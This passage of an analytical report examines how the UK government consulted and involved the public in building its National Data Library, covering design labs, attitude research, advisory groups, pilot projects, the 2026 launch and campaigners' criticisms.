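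The lab's purpose was to plan how to involve people later, so it was not itself attitude research, consultation, deliberation or participation. Its value therefore depends on what DSIT did next. In its 2024–25 annual report, Connected by Data explained that it had given the department a detailed write-up and hoped to develop "a more concrete approach" with officials. It aimed for at least the library and the Office for Statistics Regulation, which sets standards for official statistics, to adopt practical guidance on public involvement the following year. A similar lab with the regulator led to a toolkit for statisticians, published in autumn 2025. Connected by Data's 2025–26 report describes that success but mentions no equivalent for the library.

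The lab shows that the officials building the library were thinking about participation before anyone had criticised the Action Plan for leaving it out. But it is a poor defence of the plan, which Clifford had been due to deliver in September, before the lab. It also makes the government's formal response harder to excuse, because ministers did not add a sentence about involving the public in the library, though they had five weeks after the lab to do so.

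### What the Blueprint promised

Eight days after the Action Plan, DSIT's *A blueprint for modern digital government* (2025) set out how the government would reform digital public services. The government promised to set up "the right routes" for working with the public, public servants, civil society and businesses, and to do more of its work in the open "so that people can help shape changes that affect them". Connected by Data's *Upcoming and previous events* quotes a further promise that civil society groups would be "invited to co-design services" with communities and public sector workers.

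Connected by Data says it influenced the Blueprint. This is plausible, since Peter Kyle thanks Tennison's advisory panel in the foreword, but the only evidence of influence is the organisation's own account. Any influence Tennison had would have come through the panel, because a response to the Action Plan could hardly have changed a document published the following week.

The promise of co-design applies only to services. Parents could, for example, help design a form for claiming free school meals without having any say over which companies can use the data they enter. For the library, DSIT promised to make data easier to find and reuse, and to open it to industry, the voluntary sector, start-ups and academics. This treats charities as users of data, much like companies.

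DSIT also said it would seek input on a more detailed roadmap from central government, the wider public sector, civil society and technology companies, but it did not list the public. According to UK Parliament's *A roadmap for modern digital government 2025-2030* (2026), DSIT promised the roadmap for summer 2025 and published it in January 2026, when ministers said they would work "most importantly, with the public".

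The government has set up the Responsible AI Advisory Panel planned in the Blueprint. Tennison now chairs it, and Adam Cantwell-Corn, Connected by Data's head of campaigns and policy, sits on it for the Trades Union Congress, so two critics of government policy can put their arguments directly to officials. However, the panel advises on the responsible use of AI across government and has no specific responsibility for the library.

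### Attitude research and expert advice

The focus groups and interviews that Ipsos ran for DSIT in early 2025 were attitude research. They came at a useful stage, before the department had decided what the library would be. But the government did not publish the findings until more than a year after the last interview, less than two months before it launched the library.

It is unclear what effect the research had. Ipsos found that the word "library" fed people's worries about a central database, but the government kept the name. The library now sticks to the kind of non-personal data that participants preferred, but no published source attributes this to the research. O'Malley offers another explanation in *We finally (sort of) know what the National Data Library is*. He thinks DSIT started small because it was still unsure what the library was for, and recalls someone telling him that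 the library's team was hiring talented people but suffered from a "lack of strategic direction".

Organisations had more chances to contribute than individuals did. The OECD's *UK National Data Library (NDL)* (2026) reports that more than 200 were consulted. In September 2025 DSIT also set up an Expert Advisory Group to "support and challenge" the library's design. The government's Chief Data Officer, Aimee Smith, co-chaired it with Dom Hallas, who runs the Startup Coalition, a lobby group for young technology companies. The other ten members included five academics, a director of the AI company Faculty and Rachel Coldicutt, an expert on the social effects of technology, but none joined as an ordinary member of the public.

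The expert advisory group could review proposals and advise on how to strengthen public confidence, but it could not make decisions, according to *National Data Library Expert Advisory Group* (2026). It closed in September 2026, after a year. The library's officials now consult unnamed external advisers and chief data officers inside government.

Meanwhile, in November 2025, DSIT gave esynergy a £650,000 contract to design a "federated" architecture, in which public bodies keep their own data and share the means of access to it. The OECD lists "ongoing citizen engagement" among the library's design principles, but the only such engagement the government could cite at that point was the Ipsos study.

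### Five projects and a survey

In June 2025, DSIT announced more than £100 million for the library. In a progress update on 26 January 2026, it said it had engaged citizens through attitude research, as well as organisations in academia, business and the public sector. It named five outside bodies whose reports it had considered, including the Tony Blair Institute and the Startup Coalition. It didn't mention the design lab or Tennison's policy brief, though the list of reports was not meant to be complete.

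The update introduced five test projects, which the government calls kickstarters:

- combining records of earnings, benefits and energy use to find households that need help with their bills;
- connecting services for people with long-term health conditions, so that they don't have to keep repeating themselves;
- bringing together data on adult social care for councils, care providers and researchers;
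- preparing legal records from the National Archives for AI tools that advise small businesses;
- making Met Office data easier for businesses and councils to use.

The last two raise few privacy questions, but the energy project is much more sensitive. A family might welcome an automatic discount but not want its energy supplier to learn that it claims benefits. Somebody has to decide who sees the combined records and whether a household can refuse. The government chose to explore the idea without describing any plan to ask the affected households about either question.

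The Government Digital Service, which runs the library, asked potential users which existing data would help their work, what new data the government should collect and how to make data easier to find. techUK told its members about the survey in *Government plans to maximise public sector data* (2026). The 15-minute survey was open to businesses, researchers and public bodies until 28 February, and the answers would "directly influence which datasets should be prioritised and made available".

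The survey was a reasonable consultation if the aim was to find out what users needed, and it resembled the open calls that Clifford had recommended. But DSIT was now offering people who wanted the data some influence over which datasets to open, and it had made no comparable promise when it asked the public about their hopes and fears.

### The launch and the library in November 2026

The government launched the library on 5 June 2026, together with a sixth project on children's early years. Leeds, Hammersmith and Fulham, and councils in the Liverpool City Region are exploring how to connect information from health visitors, nurseries and other services so that children can get help before they start school. If a health visitor and a nursery worker each notice a problem but record it on separate pieces of paper, nobody may realise that the child needs support.

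The councils and health professionals are asking parents about their experiences. Parents can also sign up to join the project, according to the government's press release, *Faster support for children to get school ready as Tech Sec*. This is the closest any of the projects has come to public participation, because parents' answers could still change how the services share information. In September, *Connecting data to enable modern digital government* (Durkee, Gaydhani and Richards, 2026) still described the project as exploring how to connect the information. But the government framed the question narrowly, asking parents where better sharing could have helped them. It would learn more by also asking what they would not want a nursery or council to know.

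O'Malley found little connection between the early years project and the library, except that both involve data. The library is a relaunch of data.gov.uk, the government's open data website since 2010. Ian Murray, the digital minister, told him it was "essentially the top skin for what we've already got". Murray expected it eventually to help with personal data too, and to support commercial uses. He said the government did not yet have a rule for deciding which data to give away and which to charge for.

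Responsibility for the library has since moved from DSIT to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. In October a minister there told Parliament that the library had more than 80 new pages of selected data and listed over 46,000 other datasets.

The library's users have had a clear effect on its website. They complained most about broken links. Lanman and Panayotova report that by 12 November the team had removed 60,818 of them and, with help from the bodies that publish the data, cut the proportion of links that were broken from over 30% to about 7%. Anyone can suggest data through a feedback form, and people with an account on GitHub, a site for software developers, can comment on pages before they go live. In *The National Data Library roadmap* (2026), the team promises to use this feedback in its plans. This is a form of consultation, but mostly with people who already use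 government data; a parent worried about school records, for example, is unlikely to comment on a draft page on GitHub.

The roadmap's long-term aims include helping users find public sector data "beyond open data", though the team has not committed to this. The roadmap doesn't mention a public panel or new legislation.

### Connected by Data's later campaigns

Connected by Data later argued for participation in other areas. When the Prime Minister announced a national drive to teach AI skills to students and workers, Tim Davies, Connected by Data's research and practice director, drafted an open letter with other campaigners and academics. Davies (2025), in *Critical AI literacy for all*, welcomed the £187 million investment in skills but asked for courses that would help everyone, including older people and marginalised communities, understand AI's effects on society. The letter argued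 that the public needs this understanding to shape how the country uses AI, and claimed that fewer than a quarter of people feel decisions about AI represent their views.

Seventy people signed the first letter, including three members of the 2023 People's Panel on AI. They asked to meet officials to plan the courses together. Feryal Clark, then a junior minister at DSIT, replied, but in early 2026 the government launched an AI Skills Hub without involving community groups, according to Connected by Data. More than 100 people signed a second letter, which was still unanswered when the organisation wrote its annual report.

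In October 2025, at an international summit on open government in Spain, Connected by Data and the group ParticipationAI launched principles for involving the public when governments buy AI systems. Governments often make important choices about AI during procurement, in private and without hearing from the communities affected. Once a council has signed a five-year contract for software to assess benefit claims, for example, it has few decisions left on which to consult claimants. The principles partly grew out of a workshop with British councils and researchers that June. A second group from the workshop, led by the Local Government Association, asked DSIT to fund a local project on AI governance, but the proposal is not currently moving forward.

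Connected by Data has also focused more on workers. From July 2025 to April 2026 it helped nine education unions learn to negotiate over AI. Tennison argues in *Ten lessons on public sector AI from our work with education* that staff know what works in practice, and that unions notice risks to a whole workforce that individuals may miss. Unions have members and bargaining power, which a temporary citizens' panel lacks. But teachers' interests sometimes differ from those of parents or pupils, so a stronger voice for unions can't replace public participation.

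### Whether the government has listened

A minister could defend the government's record by saying that it asked people for their views before deciding what to build, consulted more than 200 organisations and then started cautiously. The library doesn't expose anyone's personal records, and routine work such as repairing broken links doesn't need a citizens' jury. The government has also been willing to involve the public elsewhere. It planned a People's Panel on digital ID for May to July 2026, with Tennison on the oversight board, and the Department for Education used students' views in its safety standards for AI.

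Campaigners could answer that these examples show what the government could have done for the library. The government has published no record of a public deliberation about the library, or of members of the public changing a decision about access to data. The survey that promised respondents influence over which datasets to open went to businesses, researchers and public bodies. Ipsos' participants asked for continuing consultation and a say in how the library is run, but so far they have only a feedback form.

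The campaigners have the better case, though it would be weaker if the government planned to keep the library as a directory of open data. The library's test projects already involve benefits and children's development. A separate Health Data Research Service, with up to £600 million from the government and the Wellcome Trust, is due to start work by December 2026 and to collaborate with the library. The service will eventually give researchers a single point of access to national health data. Officials will have to decide who can use such records and for what purposes, and they could still ask a public panel to help set the rules.
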